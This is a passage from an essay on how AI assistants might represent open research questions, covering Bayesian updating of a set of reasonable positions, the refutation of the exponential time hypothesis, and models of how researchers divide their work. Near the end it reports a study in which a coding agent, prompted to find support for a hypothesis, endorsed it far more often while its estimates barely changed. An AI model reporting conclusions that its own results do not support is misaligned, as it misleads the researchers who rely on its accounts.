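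Showing a model real survey results improved its predictions much more than combining it with other models. On weekly American polls, the best model was worth 31 respondents. Combining it with 12 others raised this figure to 33. Showing it the real results of three other questions from the same survey raised the figure to 39, and showing it the results of half the survey raised it to 50. Nobody seems to have tried this with a research field, but it would be easy to test by asking specialists a few questions about honesty training, giving a model most of the results, and seeing how well it predicts the rest.

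## How should the set of reasonable positions change as evidence comes in?

A survey records what specialists thought on the day they filled it in. Suppose that a week later someone trains a much larger model with method M and catches it lying in a test. Position C, that the method will fail, now deserves a higher probability, but its figure in the survey is still 12%.

How much more depends on how likely the result was under each position. Bayes' theorem multiplies each starting credence by the probability of the result if that position is true, then divides by the total so that the new credences add up to 1:

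P(position | result) = P(position) × P(result | position) / P(result)

In the table, the starting credences equal the specialists' shares. That is only for convenience, and the probabilities of the result are invented.

| Position | Credence before | Probability of the result if the position is true | Product | Credence after | Latest survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: works as it stands | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.29 | 55% |
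| B: works only with changes | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.060 | 0.32 | 30% |
| C: fails | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.072 | 0.38 | 12% |
| D: works better than now | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 3% |

C goes from third place to first, but it is still more likely to be false than true, so nobody should drop A or B yet. If another team got an equally telling result from a separate experiment, C would reach 71% and A would fall to 9%.

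D loses almost half its credence, although the result counts no more against D than against A. The odds between the two are still 55 to 3, and both lose credence because C gains credence.

A new survey wouldn't necessarily put C at 38%. If all 100 specialists held the credences in the table and each named the position they thought most likely, they would all have answered A before the result and C after it. Answers in a real field would fall somewhere between these two extremes, partly because some specialists wouldn't have read the result yet.

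The calculation also assumes that one of the listed positions is true. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch describes a case where his list was too short. In October 2026 OpenAI showed that the time needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows no faster than about n^2.25. Gasarch expected either that someone would improve on 2.25 or that nobody would for a long time and people would begin to suspect it was optimal. He had never considered that someone might prove it optimal, as OpenAI did in November for arithmetic circuits, a standard model of computation. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability, so an outcome given zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence.

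One remedy is to keep some credence for "none of these". Suppose it gets 5% on the question about method M, and then a result appears that had only a 1% chance under each of A to D. The relative credences of the four positions don't change, because the result was equally unlikely under each. But if the result had a 20% chance under some unlisted explanation, "none of these" rises from 5% to 51%. A result that is unlikely under every listed position is therefore a reason to look for a missing one.

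### Rules for entering and leaving the window

Credences change gradually, but a position is either in the window or out of it, so someone has to choose a cutoff. With a single cutoff of 2%, D starts in the window at 3% and drops out when the result lowers it to 1.6%. If a minor finding then favors D by a factor of 1.4, D returns at 2.2%, and an equally minor finding against it removes it again. Researchers who ask a month apart can get different lists even though the evidence has barely changed.

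To avoid this problem, a position could enter the window at 3% and leave only when it falls below 1%, just as a thermostat switches the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one. D would then stay in the window through all of these small changes. A second result as damaging as the original one would lower it to 0.5% and remove it from the window.

The drawback is that a position's inclusion depends on its history. Two positions can both have 2% credence, but the one already in the window stays in while the new one stays out. This favors old ideas, so the entry threshold should be low.

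A credence threshold is also only a proxy for whether a position is worth investigating. A position that takes very little effort to test, or that would be disastrous to ignore, could deserve a place in the set even at a credence of half a percent.

Besides thresholds, there needs to be a rule for when to recalculate the credences. One option is a fixed date, such as every January. This takes little effort and doesn't depend on anyone noticing a particular paper, but the average finding waits six months for an annual review. Another option is to name the findings that would trigger a review. For method M, one might be that a model at least ten times larger than today's, trained with M, lies in a blind test. Naming the finding in advance makes it harder for the inventors of M to explain it away, and the review can start the day the finding is reported. But the list can't include findings nobody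 has imagined. It makes sense to use both, so that named findings trigger reviews quickly and the fixed date covers the rest.

Someone also has to request the review. The inventors of M have little reason to do so when a result goes against them, and their strongest critics might ask too often. A workable rule would let anyone request a review if they name the finding and explain why it is more likely under one position than another. At least one specialist who holds a different position from the requester would have to agree that the finding warrants a review. In the example, a supporter of A could agree to this while still expecting M to work. Software could flag papers that match the named findings, regardless of who has final authority over the window.

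### A hypothesis refuted by proof

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT (the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses have three variables each) needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. The strong version, SETH, is roughly the conjecture that for formulas with longer clauses, no algorithm does much better than trying all 2^n assignments.

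Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed ETH in 1999, were cautious about it. In *Exact Complexity and Satisfiability* (2013), their evidence was that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would also give fast algorithms for a whole class of other problems, and they wrote that they could not resolve the question. Other theorists sounded more confident. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Lance Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions such as SETH, but that computer scientists would probably not disprove them soon. *An Invitation to “Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems”* (January 2026), published nine months before the refutation, called SETH "by now a well-accepted hypothesis".

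Ryan Williams was the main dissenter to put numbers on his doubts. Seto, in *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, reproduces the estimates that Williams published in 2019:

| Statement | Williams's estimate that it is true |
|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | 80% |
| ETH | 70% |
| SETH | 25% |

According to a quotation on Stack Exchange, Williams described the numbers as "nothing too rigorous" and thought their order mattered more. SETH implies ETH, and ETH implies P ≠ NP, so each estimate should be no higher than the one above it, and his estimates meet that condition.

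Williams explained the low estimates to Peterman, whose *MIT Complexity Theorist* described disbelief in SETH as a minority opinion. Theorists are often surprised by how fast an algorithm can be, Williams said, but when they prove that a problem is hard, it is nearly always one they already believed was hard. Fortnow had drawn the opposite lesson from the same history. Other theorists had argued from past surprises, and in Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018) he replied that they were picking out the lottery winners and that the field had seen no surprise on that scale since the early 1990s.

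The algorithm that OpenAI announced in October 2026 solves 3-SAT in a running time of at most

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

apart from a factor that grows much more slowly. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, so ETH is false and SETH falls with it. As Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI included a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

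Williams had given a 30% probability to ETH being false, which was better by a factor of six than an estimate of 5%. SETH doesn't count as another success, since it had to be false if ETH was, and one event can't show that anybody is well calibrated. Still, 30% is far above any reasonable threshold for including a research position in the window. An assistant that judged the field by phrases such as "well-accepted" could have left this possibility out, but a single published table of estimates would have been enough reason to include it.

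Once there was a proof, thresholds no longer mattered. A valid refutation is impossible if ETH is true, so credence in ETH falls to 0, even if every specialist had been 99.9% sure of it. ETH can become a reasonable position again only if someone finds a mistake. Lean rules out mistakes in the steps, but the statement it checked could differ slightly from what people wanted to know. Szeider checked for this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the Lean statement is correct. The bound in the Lean statement is slightly weaker than the paper's, but it still refutes ETH.

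The reviewers were well chosen. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), OpenAI asked Williams to lead the outside effort to understand and verify the result, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. The group therefore included a prominent doubter of SETH and both people who had proposed ETH. OpenAI didn't pay them or ask them to sign confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo called the first version they received completely unreadable, and the team prepared a clearer one before the release.

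Naming in advance a finding that would trigger a review would have worked very well here. "A verified algorithm for 3-SAT that takes less than exponential time" is an obvious finding to list, and it would have triggered a review within a day. With reviews every January, ETH would have stayed in the window for another two months. An annual review is close to useless in a field moving this fast. Gasarch joked in November that, given current AI, "a long time" without progress on matrix multiplication might mean 23 or 35 days.

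Removing ETH from the window was easier than updating the claims that depended on it. Theorists had used ETH and SETH to argue that many other problems are hard, and Fortnow points out that those conclusions aren't false just because the hypotheses are. They have lost their support, so a reviewer has to move them from "true if ETH is" back to "open". Other claims hardly changed. The new algorithm gives nothing new for the traveling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Szeider calculated that even the better of OpenAI's two algorithms is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Anyone who predicted that refuting ETH wouldn't speed up practical software was right, at least about this algorithm.

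Within a week, Gasarch suggested a replacement for ETH in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), namely that for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps. This belongs in the window of reasonable positions, but with less confidence than theorists used to have in ETH. Much of the evidence for it is that nobody has found such an algorithm. Gasarch gave the same reason for believing ETH and two other hardness assumptions in a note from about two years earlier, which the post includes, and AI systems refuted all three in October. Reviewers should therefore discount this kind of evidence wherever else the field relies on it.

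### Do single neurons mix unrelated concepts?

A proof is unlikely to settle whether many neurons, the individual units of a neural network, mix unrelated concepts. The standard view is that they do. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, superposition, is that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers have therefore spent years training additional models to separate the concepts.

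In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. The essay blames ordinary design problems for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after later improvements in design, with no change in size or training data. The neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both have, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

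The same news report includes two of the objections. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's point is compatible with most of Cammarata's, since someone could know what each neuron responds to and still not know how billions of them work together. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the essay.

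Cammarata helped build the older view, so the change of mind is more informative than the same essay from a lifelong skeptic. But Goodfire's business is understanding how models work internally, so the company benefits if people believe this is feasible.

More evidence arrived in November. Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. In a technical paper, Goodfire researchers tested one language model by switching off all but its most active neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word). In the parts of the network they tested, keeping 7.8% of the neurons raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

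inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs falls from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest, which sounds like good news for Cammarata. But the largest version has so many more neurons that it needs about twenty times as many for each token. Neither number directly tests the disputed claim, because a model could use few neurons at a time even if each of them had several unrelated jobs.

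Definitions matter here too, because some of the people who disagree about whether neurons mix concepts may expect the same measurements. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, where a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative would count as clean on both sides. The phrase "rarely two at once" also allows for a neuron that does unrelated jobs at different times.

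Both positions belong in the window, and how quickly the new one should have entered depends on the evidence and the threshold for entry. Suppose that a reviewer gave the new position a 2% chance of being true in September, and thought that the October essay and Anthropic's November work were each three times as likely if it is true as if it is false. The reviewer's credence would rise to 6% and then 16%. The position would have entered in October with a threshold of 3%, or in November with a threshold of 10%. Entering a month late would do little harm. Removing the old view would be a larger mistake, because many specialists still hold it and nobody has refuted it. Goodfire's November paper should also count for less than one from an unconnected lab, since Cammarata's colleagues wrote it.

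A named finding could still help. For example, a lab with no stake in the answer could choose neurons at random from several families of models and have people label what each neuron does, without knowing which view the labels would support. The results wouldn't settle the dispute the way the Lean proof settled the one over ETH, but they could raise or lower credence in the new view by a lot.

### The way back for a rejected position

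The bacterial theory of stomach ulcers was outside medicine's Overton window for about 30 years. Some early researchers had reported bacteria in the human stomach, but in 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer looked for them in tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found none. For decades afterwards, most specialists blamed ulcers on acid and stress and thought that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach.

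In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Australia, noticed curved bacteria in a stomach sample. Barry Marshall joined him in 1981, and the next year they grew the bacterium now known as *Helicobacter pylori*. They reported in *The Lancet* in 1984 that nearly all their ulcer patients had it. The same year, Marshall drank a culture of it and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer. A trial that Marshall and colleagues published in 1988 was more persuasive. Within a year of healing, ulcers returned in 84% of patients whose infection had persisted and 21% of those whose infection had cleared. In 1994 a US National Institutes of Health panel recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection, and in 2005 Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize.

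The theory should have returned to the research window by 1984. The evidence was only a correlation, and the bacteria might have been settling in stomachs that were already damaged, but that possibility was worth investigating. Doctors had good reason to wait for trials before changing their treatment, so the theory could reasonably have entered the window for patients several years after it entered the one for researchers.

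The 25 years before Warren's discovery are harder to excuse. Palmer's tissue stain was bad at showing this kind of bacterium, so he would probably have found few or none whether or not they were there. The likelihood ratio was close to 1, so the study should barely have changed anyone's credence. But it discouraged others from looking, which left reviewers with no new evidence to consider.

Something similar happens in mathematics. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so the reputation can become self-fulfilling.

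A rough calculation shows how much exclusion can slow a position's return. Suppose a true position has 1% credence and needs 3% to enter the window, and each study of it multiplies its odds by 1.5. It then needs three studies. These would take six months at six studies a year, a rate that a position in the window might get. If exclusion reduces the rate to one study every two years, they would take six years.

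The most useful safeguard would probably be a public record of the test each excluded position failed, the method used, and a finding that would bring the position back. Exclusions could lapse after five years unless a reviewer confirmed that the test still looked sound, and a lack of recent work wouldn't be grounds for renewal. Under this rule, someone would have had to ask in 1959 whether Palmer's stain could show the bacteria, and a pathologist could have checked in an afternoon. Most excluded positions would fail again, since the ulcer case is famous because rejected theories rarely win, but rechecking an old test takes little work when nothing has changed.

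It also helps if funders support people who are trying to prove the majority wrong. Seto believed that SETH was false, admitted to having no real evidence, and won a Japanese government grant for research towards refuting it. Williams told Peterman that his own attempts to refute SETH had all failed, some of them ridiculously, but that studying the failures had helped him solve other problems. AI systems refuted SETH before either of them could, but Williams's experience shows that work on an unpopular position can be useful even when it fails.

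### Matching opinions that change

Distributional pluralism tracks the distribution of views in a reference population rather than a set of reasonable positions. That distribution shifts as people change their minds, so a model that matched it last year may not match it now. Running a new survey after every important result is slow. A tempting shortcut is to take a model that reproduces the old survey's results, tell it about the new finding, and ask it the survey questions again.

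*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, November 2026) gives a reason to doubt that this would work. Guan used data from an earlier experiment in which people rated from 1 to 7 their confidence in a religious or scientific belief whose mechanism they did not know. They then imagined that a trusted expert who shared the belief called the mechanism "unknown" or "a mystery", and rated their confidence again. Guan gave six language models the survey profiles of about 1,000 participants and had each model answer as those people.

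| | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting confidence, religious beliefs | 5.39 | 5.08 to 5.49 |
| Starting confidence, scientific beliefs | 5.93 | 5.27 to 6.02 |
| Change after "a mystery", religious beliefs | −0.61 | −0.25 to +0.09 |
| Change after "a mystery", scientific beliefs | −1.13 | −1.58 to −1.01 |

The models started close to the people, but on religious beliefs even the most responsive model moved less than half as far as people did. On scientific beliefs, the models moved about as far as people or further, so no single correction, such as doubling every change, would make them match. Guan also ran a control on three of the models, asking the question again without any expert. Their confidence hardly changed, so the expert's answer seems to have caused the drops.

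The participants were mostly Christian Americans, and an expert's admission of ignorance is very different from an experiment on method M. The comparison also covers only average confidence, not the whole spread of answers. But there is no obvious reason to expect models to predict specialists' reactions any better, and those reactions to a new result probably depend on details that no profile mentions, such as whether the specialists trust the lab.

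An easy test of the shortcut is whether it does better than reusing the old survey. Suppose that after the new result, specialists move from 55/30/12/3 to 40/30/28/2. The old survey is now off by a total variation distance of 0.16. If a model told about the result predicts 25/25/48/2, its distance is 0.20. The model correctly predicted that C would gain, but the old survey is still closer to what specialists now think.

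Even a model that tracked a field's opinion perfectly would respond to new evidence as slowly as the field does. In 1984, a model that matched the opinions of stomach specialists would almost never have named bacteria as the cause of ulcers, although the best evidence for that answer was already in print.

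## What would each proposal do to a research field over time?

A stomach specialist in 1984 could have doubted that bacteria cause ulcers and still wanted a few colleagues to investigate the idea. A field's discoveries depend more directly on what its members work on than on what they believe. An assistant can influence both, since researchers may ask it what is true about method M and what they should study next.

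The philosopher Philip Kitcher uses a story about chemistry in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) to show why the difference matters. Just before noon on April 23, 1787, the evidence slightly favors the old phlogiston theory of burning over Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry, by 0.51 to 0.49. At noon Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the two numbers. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, the whole field switches theories as soon as the news arrives, although the balance of evidence has barely changed, and Kitcher calls such a community badly run.

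An assistant that gave every chemist the best-supported theory could produce the situation in the story. Matching the chemists' opinions wouldn't help, because in the story they all agree. An Overton-pluralistic answer would include both theories before and after noon, but each chemist would still have to choose one to work on.

Working on the less likely theory makes sense for a researcher who wants their community to find the answer and knows that plenty of others are already working on the favorite. Kitcher accepts that someone who only wanted to hold true beliefs would have no reason to choose that theory, since working on a theory that is probably false will probably produce more falsehoods.

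### How to split the work

In another of Kitcher's stories, chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or guess using toy models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so everyone uses them, and they never find the structure because only the toy models would have revealed it.

Kitcher gives a formula for the chance that an approach succeeds when n people work on it:

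chance of success = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance that the approach would succeed with unlimited people, and k measures how quickly extra people help. Suppose 100 researchers can work on method M, with p = 60%, or on a rival method R, with p = 20%. Let k be 0.05 for both, and assume at most one can succeed, so the chance that either succeeds is the sum of their separate chances.

| Researchers on M | Researchers on R | Chance that the field succeeds |
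|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 59.6% |
| 85 | 15 | 69.7% |
| 61 | 39 | 74.3% |
| 50 | 50 | 73.4% |

The best split is 61 people on M and 39 on R, even though everyone agrees that M is three times as promising. The hundredth person on M adds only 0.02 percentage points to the field's chance of success, while the first person on R adds about one point.

Neither pluralism proposal aims for the best split. If researchers ask which method is more promising, a model that matches their field's opinions always answers M, and if they all follow it, the field ends up in the top row. If an assistant lists both methods and users choose evenly, the field does almost as well as it can, provided R has a reasonable chance of success. If R's p were 2% instead of 20%, an even split would succeed 56.9% of the time, which is worse than putting everyone on M.

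The 85 to 15 split arises if researchers only want to win a prize for solving the problem. Each person's chance of winning is their group's chance of solving it divided by the size of the group, so people leave the crowded method until nobody gains by switching. Kitcher concludes that these selfish researchers can do better as a field than high-minded ones who all choose the best method.

Michael Strevens developed this idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Science gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, even if someone else was a week behind. Strevens argues that this rule allocates effort efficiently when a second success adds little benefit, as is usually the case in research, where a molecule's structure, for example, only needs to be found once.

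These results depend on researchers knowing roughly how promising each method is and how many people are using it, which Kitcher admits is an idealization. In a criticism mentioned on Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg argue that slightly weakening two of the assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models changes the results. An assistant that reported how many people were working on each method would give researchers some of the information they lack.

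Some approaches also need a critical mass of people. In Kitcher's second formula, which covers these approaches, the first few people achieve very little. If an approach needs 40 people to reach its full potential, 20 people achieve half of that potential and three achieve 1.6%. An assistant that samples from a field's opinions might send three of 100 researchers, each in a different city, to position D, and they would accomplish almost nothing. Kitcher suggests that laboratory heads can help because they can move a whole group at once.

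### How long the variety should last

Kitcher's researchers know how promising each method is before they start. In models that the philosopher Kevin Zollman published in 2007 and 2010, researchers have to find out by trying. In the simpler version, doctors know that an old treatment works 50% of the time. A new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor repeatedly uses whichever treatment seems better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.

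A treatment produces no data if nobody uses it. In about 46% of batches of 1,000 patients, the new treatment will succeed less than half the time through bad luck. When all the doctors see one another's results, an unlucky start can turn everyone against the new treatment, and then nobody discovers the mistake. If each doctor hears from only two colleagues, someone usually keeps using it long enough to show that it is better. Zollman found that these sparsely connected groups learned more slowly but settled on the better treatment more often.

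Stubbornness had a similar benefit, because doctors who started with strong beliefs kept testing a treatment after a few bad results. But groups that were both stubborn and sparsely connected often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a field needs *transient* diversity, a variety of approaches that lasts long enough for each to be tested properly and then ends.

Sparse communication helps only under fairly narrow conditions. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the simulations with a wider range of settings (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). With ten researchers and batches of 1,000 trials, the advantage of sparse groups fell below two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared when it worked 52.5% of the time. The advantage was also small in large groups. With 100 researchers, sparse groups found the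 better treatment 100% of the time and fully connected groups 99.12% of the time, but sparse groups took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for fully connected groups.

So limiting communication is worthwhile only when the options are hard to tell apart, the group is small and each batch of data is small. Some open research questions meet these conditions, perhaps including the one about method M, if only a few dozen people study it. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that a field can keep sharing all its data if some members keep exploring the less popular option, or if everyone demands more evidence before dropping it. They also note that the need for transient diversity, unlike the benefit of sparse communication, holds in all the models they discuss.

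An assistant that everyone consults makes a field more like the fully connected group, because one unlucky result can reach everyone at about the same time. Hiding results from some users would be a bad remedy. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* distinguishes two ways to increase variety: widening the range of solutions that people consider and slowing the spread of any one solution. An Overton-pluralistic assistant widens the range for each user, while an assistant that samples positions spreads the leading one more slowly than an assistant that always names it.

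### A projection for position C

Suppose that 12% of projects on method M start from position C, for example by looking for a replacement in case M fails. In each round, every project ends and a new one takes its place. Half of the new projects follow an assistant and the other half repeat the old shares. If the assistant leads a share *a* of its followers to C, then

next share of C = ½ × current share + ½ × a

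| Assistant's answer | a | Now | After one round | After two rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only the leading position, A | 0% | 12% | 6% | 3% | 0% |
| Gives one position, matching current shares | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Lists all four, and users choose evenly | 25% | 12% | 18.5% | 21.8% | 25% |

The list helps C, but it helps D even more. In two rounds, D grows from 3% of projects to 19.5%, while A falls from 55% to 32.5%. Few specialists would want almost a fifth of their field to assume that M will work *better* on more capable models. Matching avoids this, but it preserves any mistake in how the field currently divides its effort.

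The assumption most likely to fail is that users choose evenly from the list. If 70% of them pick A because it comes first or sounds safest, and 10% pick each of the others, C falls from 12% to 11% and then 10.5%, so even a complete list can shrink a minority position. If the list reports how many specialists hold each position and users choose in the same proportions, C stays at 12%, as it does with matching.

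The projection also replaces every project at once. If only a fifth of projects end each year, and half of the new ones follow the assistant that names only A, C's share falls by a tenth each year and halves in six to seven years. A decline this slow gives people time to notice it but is also easy to miss.

Matching keeps C at 12% only if the model actually gives C 12% of the time, and models tend to give the leading answer too often. If an assistant gave C only 4% of the time, C's share would fall to 8% and then 6%.

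Even if a model matches the current shares of projects exactly, a field can lose a rare position by chance. If a field has 100 projects, three of them on D, and 100 new projects replace the old ones, each taking its position at random in proportion to the old shares, there is about a 5% chance that none of the new projects is on D. After that, a model that matches current projects will never name D again, and no later project in this example will choose it either. A model that matches a survey of beliefs could still name D, as long as someone who believes it answers the survey.

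Finally, the projection leaves out the effects of new evidence and of researchers' ambition. A failed test of M would send people towards C whatever the assistant did. Researchers who want credit might also move to C because it is neglected, as in Kitcher's prize example. But fewer projects on C also means less evidence about it, which makes it harder for C to recover.

### A simulated field with three kinds of assistant

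Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, built a more realistic model, in which researchers can test advice and reject it. A research strategy in their simulation consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, so there are about a million possible strategies. In their drug discovery example, one decision might be which animal to test on and another how to analyze the data.

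The simulation scores each strategy. In the main results, the value of each decision depends on nine others, so a change that helps one team can hurt another. This is an NK landscape, where N is the number of decisions and K is the number of other decisions each one depends on. If strategies are points on a map and scores are heights, the map has many hills, and a team that only makes changes that raise its score can get stuck on a low one.

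A simulated field has 100 researchers, who start with random strategies. Each can explore only ten of the 20 decisions without help. A round works as follows:

1. With a probability of 10%, the researcher looks at their neighbors in a random network and copies the most successful one's whole strategy.
2. Otherwise, they either ask the AI tool or try changing one decision in their own specialty. The share of these rounds in which they ask is the use rate, which ranges from 12.5% to 87.5%.
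3. They adopt the new strategy only if its score is higher. If it isn't, they have wasted the round.

The tool can advise only on the ten computational decisions among the 20. Fazelpour and colleagues varied how much these depend on the other ten, from not at all to moderately. They ran each setting 1,000 times and compared the results with those of otherwise identical fields without AI.

| Design | What the tool recommends | Effect on variety | Where it improved final scores |
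|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The computational half of the best researcher's strategy | Cut it by 25% on average | Problems that split into nearly separate parts, mostly at low to moderate use |
| Randomized | The computational half of a strategy picked at random from the top 10% of researchers | Cut it in all conditions | Problems that split into nearly separate parts, even at high use |
| Personalized | The one computational change that would most help this researcher | Kept it or slightly raised it at lower use | Most kinds of problem, to varying degrees |

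Variety here means the average number of decisions on which two researchers differ, added up over the whole run. In nearly every field, everyone ended up using the same strategy, so the measure reflects how long variety lasted.

Uniform advice did damage in two ways. If the computational decisions hardly depended on the others, the advice was often good and many researchers took it, but they could all end up with the same mediocre approach. If the computational decisions were closely connected to the others, the advice often didn't fit. For example, the best team's analysis might need data from thousands of patients, so a team with a small trial couldn't use it. Researchers rejected such advice but lost a round they could have spent exploring.

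Uniform advice was worse in the long run for more capable fields. It left researchers slightly better off at the end when they could explore only five decisions on their own, but when they could explore 15, its early gains often turned into losses. Early results were good in both cases, so judging the tool by them would have missed the later losses.

Randomizing helped with the low hills, and it did slightly better than personalizing when the two halves were completely separate. But it did not help with advice that didn't fit. Jingyi Wu's *Better than Best* reports a related result, in which groups whose members copied a randomly chosen better solution could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one.

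The randomized design resembles distributional pluralism in that different users get different single answers to the same question. But a distributionally pluralistic model draws on the whole field in proportion to how many researchers hold each view, whereas the randomized tool draws only on the ten most successful of the 100 researchers. Nobody knows who those ten are while the research question is open. The tool never recommends an approach shared by 12 researchers if none of them is in the top ten, but it recommends an approach shared by only three researchers 30% of the time if all three are in the top ten.

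None of the three designs gives users a list, so the simulation doesn't test Overton pluralism directly. The closest is a fourth design in the appendix, which compares the computational half of every other researcher's strategy and recommends the one that would work best with the user's own remaining decisions. A user who saw all these options and had perfect judgment about which one fit would choose the same one. This design substantially outperformed uniform advice, which suggests that a list could be very useful to people who can judge the options on it. But Fazelpour and colleagues say that such judgment has no clear counterpart in the real world.

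Personalized advice worked so well partly because the simulated tool knew everything about each researcher's strategy and the true score of every change it considered. A version that sometimes recommended a random change did slightly worse but showed the same overall pattern. Real researchers can't see a strategy's score, so they may adopt bad advice and discover the problem years later. Fazelpour and colleagues also warn that personalization could reinforce what people already believe, which the model can't show because its simulated researchers have no beliefs. A supporter of A who asked a personalized assistant about M might hear only about ways to improve M.

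Personalized advice also helped more when a field's researchers spent their own time on decisions the tool couldn't help with. All the designs worked best at intermediate rates of use.

AI agents don't always narrow a field's methods. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran two coding agents 20 times each on data that 73 human teams had used to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The agents' methods were at least as varied as the humans', while their estimates were broadly similar. When prompted to look for results that supported the hypothesis, one of the agents, Claude Code, endorsed it in 90% of its runs, up from 10%, although its estimates hardly changed.

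### When convergence is progress

One objection is that fields are supposed to converge. Chemists were right to give up phlogiston, and a doctor who still treated ulcers as a product of stress would be harming patients. If an assistant gets everyone to adopt a good approach sooner, the loss of variety looks like a benefit.

Less variety is sometimes better. Uniform advice reduced variety a lot on problems that split into separate parts, but scores often went up, which Fazelpour and colleagues call productive convergence. Kitcher's formula also favors concentration in small fields. With the same numbers for M and R as before, everyone should work on M if there are fewer than about 22 researchers, because each extra person still helps M so much.

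The problem is that the field converges without new evidence. In the projection, C falls from 12% of projects to 3% in two rounds, although nobody has learned anything about method M. An observer who saw 89% of projects on A might conclude that the field had tested C and rejected it. An assistant that learned from the resulting papers could make the same mistake and become even more likely to name A.

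Too much variety also wastes research effort. Suppose a decisive experiment showed that M works as it stands. If an assistant kept listing all four positions and its users chose evenly among them, three quarters of their projects would pursue answers known to be wrong. Overton pluralism lets the field converge only if someone removes refuted positions from the window, while distributional pluralism lets it converge as fast as its members change their minds.

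A field can also converge on one approach while a few researchers work on the alternative. If 100 researchers all work on M and five of them move to R, M's chance of success falls by about 0.1 percentage points, while R's rises from zero to 4.4%.

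## What should an answer to an open research question contain?

A researcher choosing between method M and a rival needs to know how likely each position on M is to be true, what evidence supports it, and how many specialists hold it. To counter false balance, Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating each answer's support or certainty alongside it. Support and certainty need separate figures, because the share of specialists who expect M to fail isn't the probability that it will.

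### Rating evidence and agreement

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, has a system for reporting how sure its authors are. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) ask authors to rate the evidence and the level of agreement before they state their confidence in a finding. Authors rate evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both ratings.

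| Ratings | What authors report |
|---|---|
| Robust evidence and high agreement | A level of confidence or a probability |
| Robust evidence or high agreement, but not both | The same if possible, otherwise just the two ratings |
| Limited evidence and low agreement | Just the two ratings |

Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and it isn't a probability. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times can be very confident that it has about a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who knows little about method M might also give it a 50% chance, but with very low confidence.

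Probabilities have a separate scale of words, on which "likely" means 66–100% and "about as likely as not" means 33–66%. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. An assistant could easily make that mistake by reporting that "M is about as likely as not to work" because 55% of specialists choose A.

The two ratings correspond roughly to suggestive evidence and wide support, the two grounds on which Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable. The table gives rough ratings for some earlier examples.

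| Position | Evidence | Agreement among researchers | Reasonable under the 2024 definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | Medium | High | Yes, on both grounds |
| Continental drift in 1925 | Medium | Low | Yes, because of the evidence |
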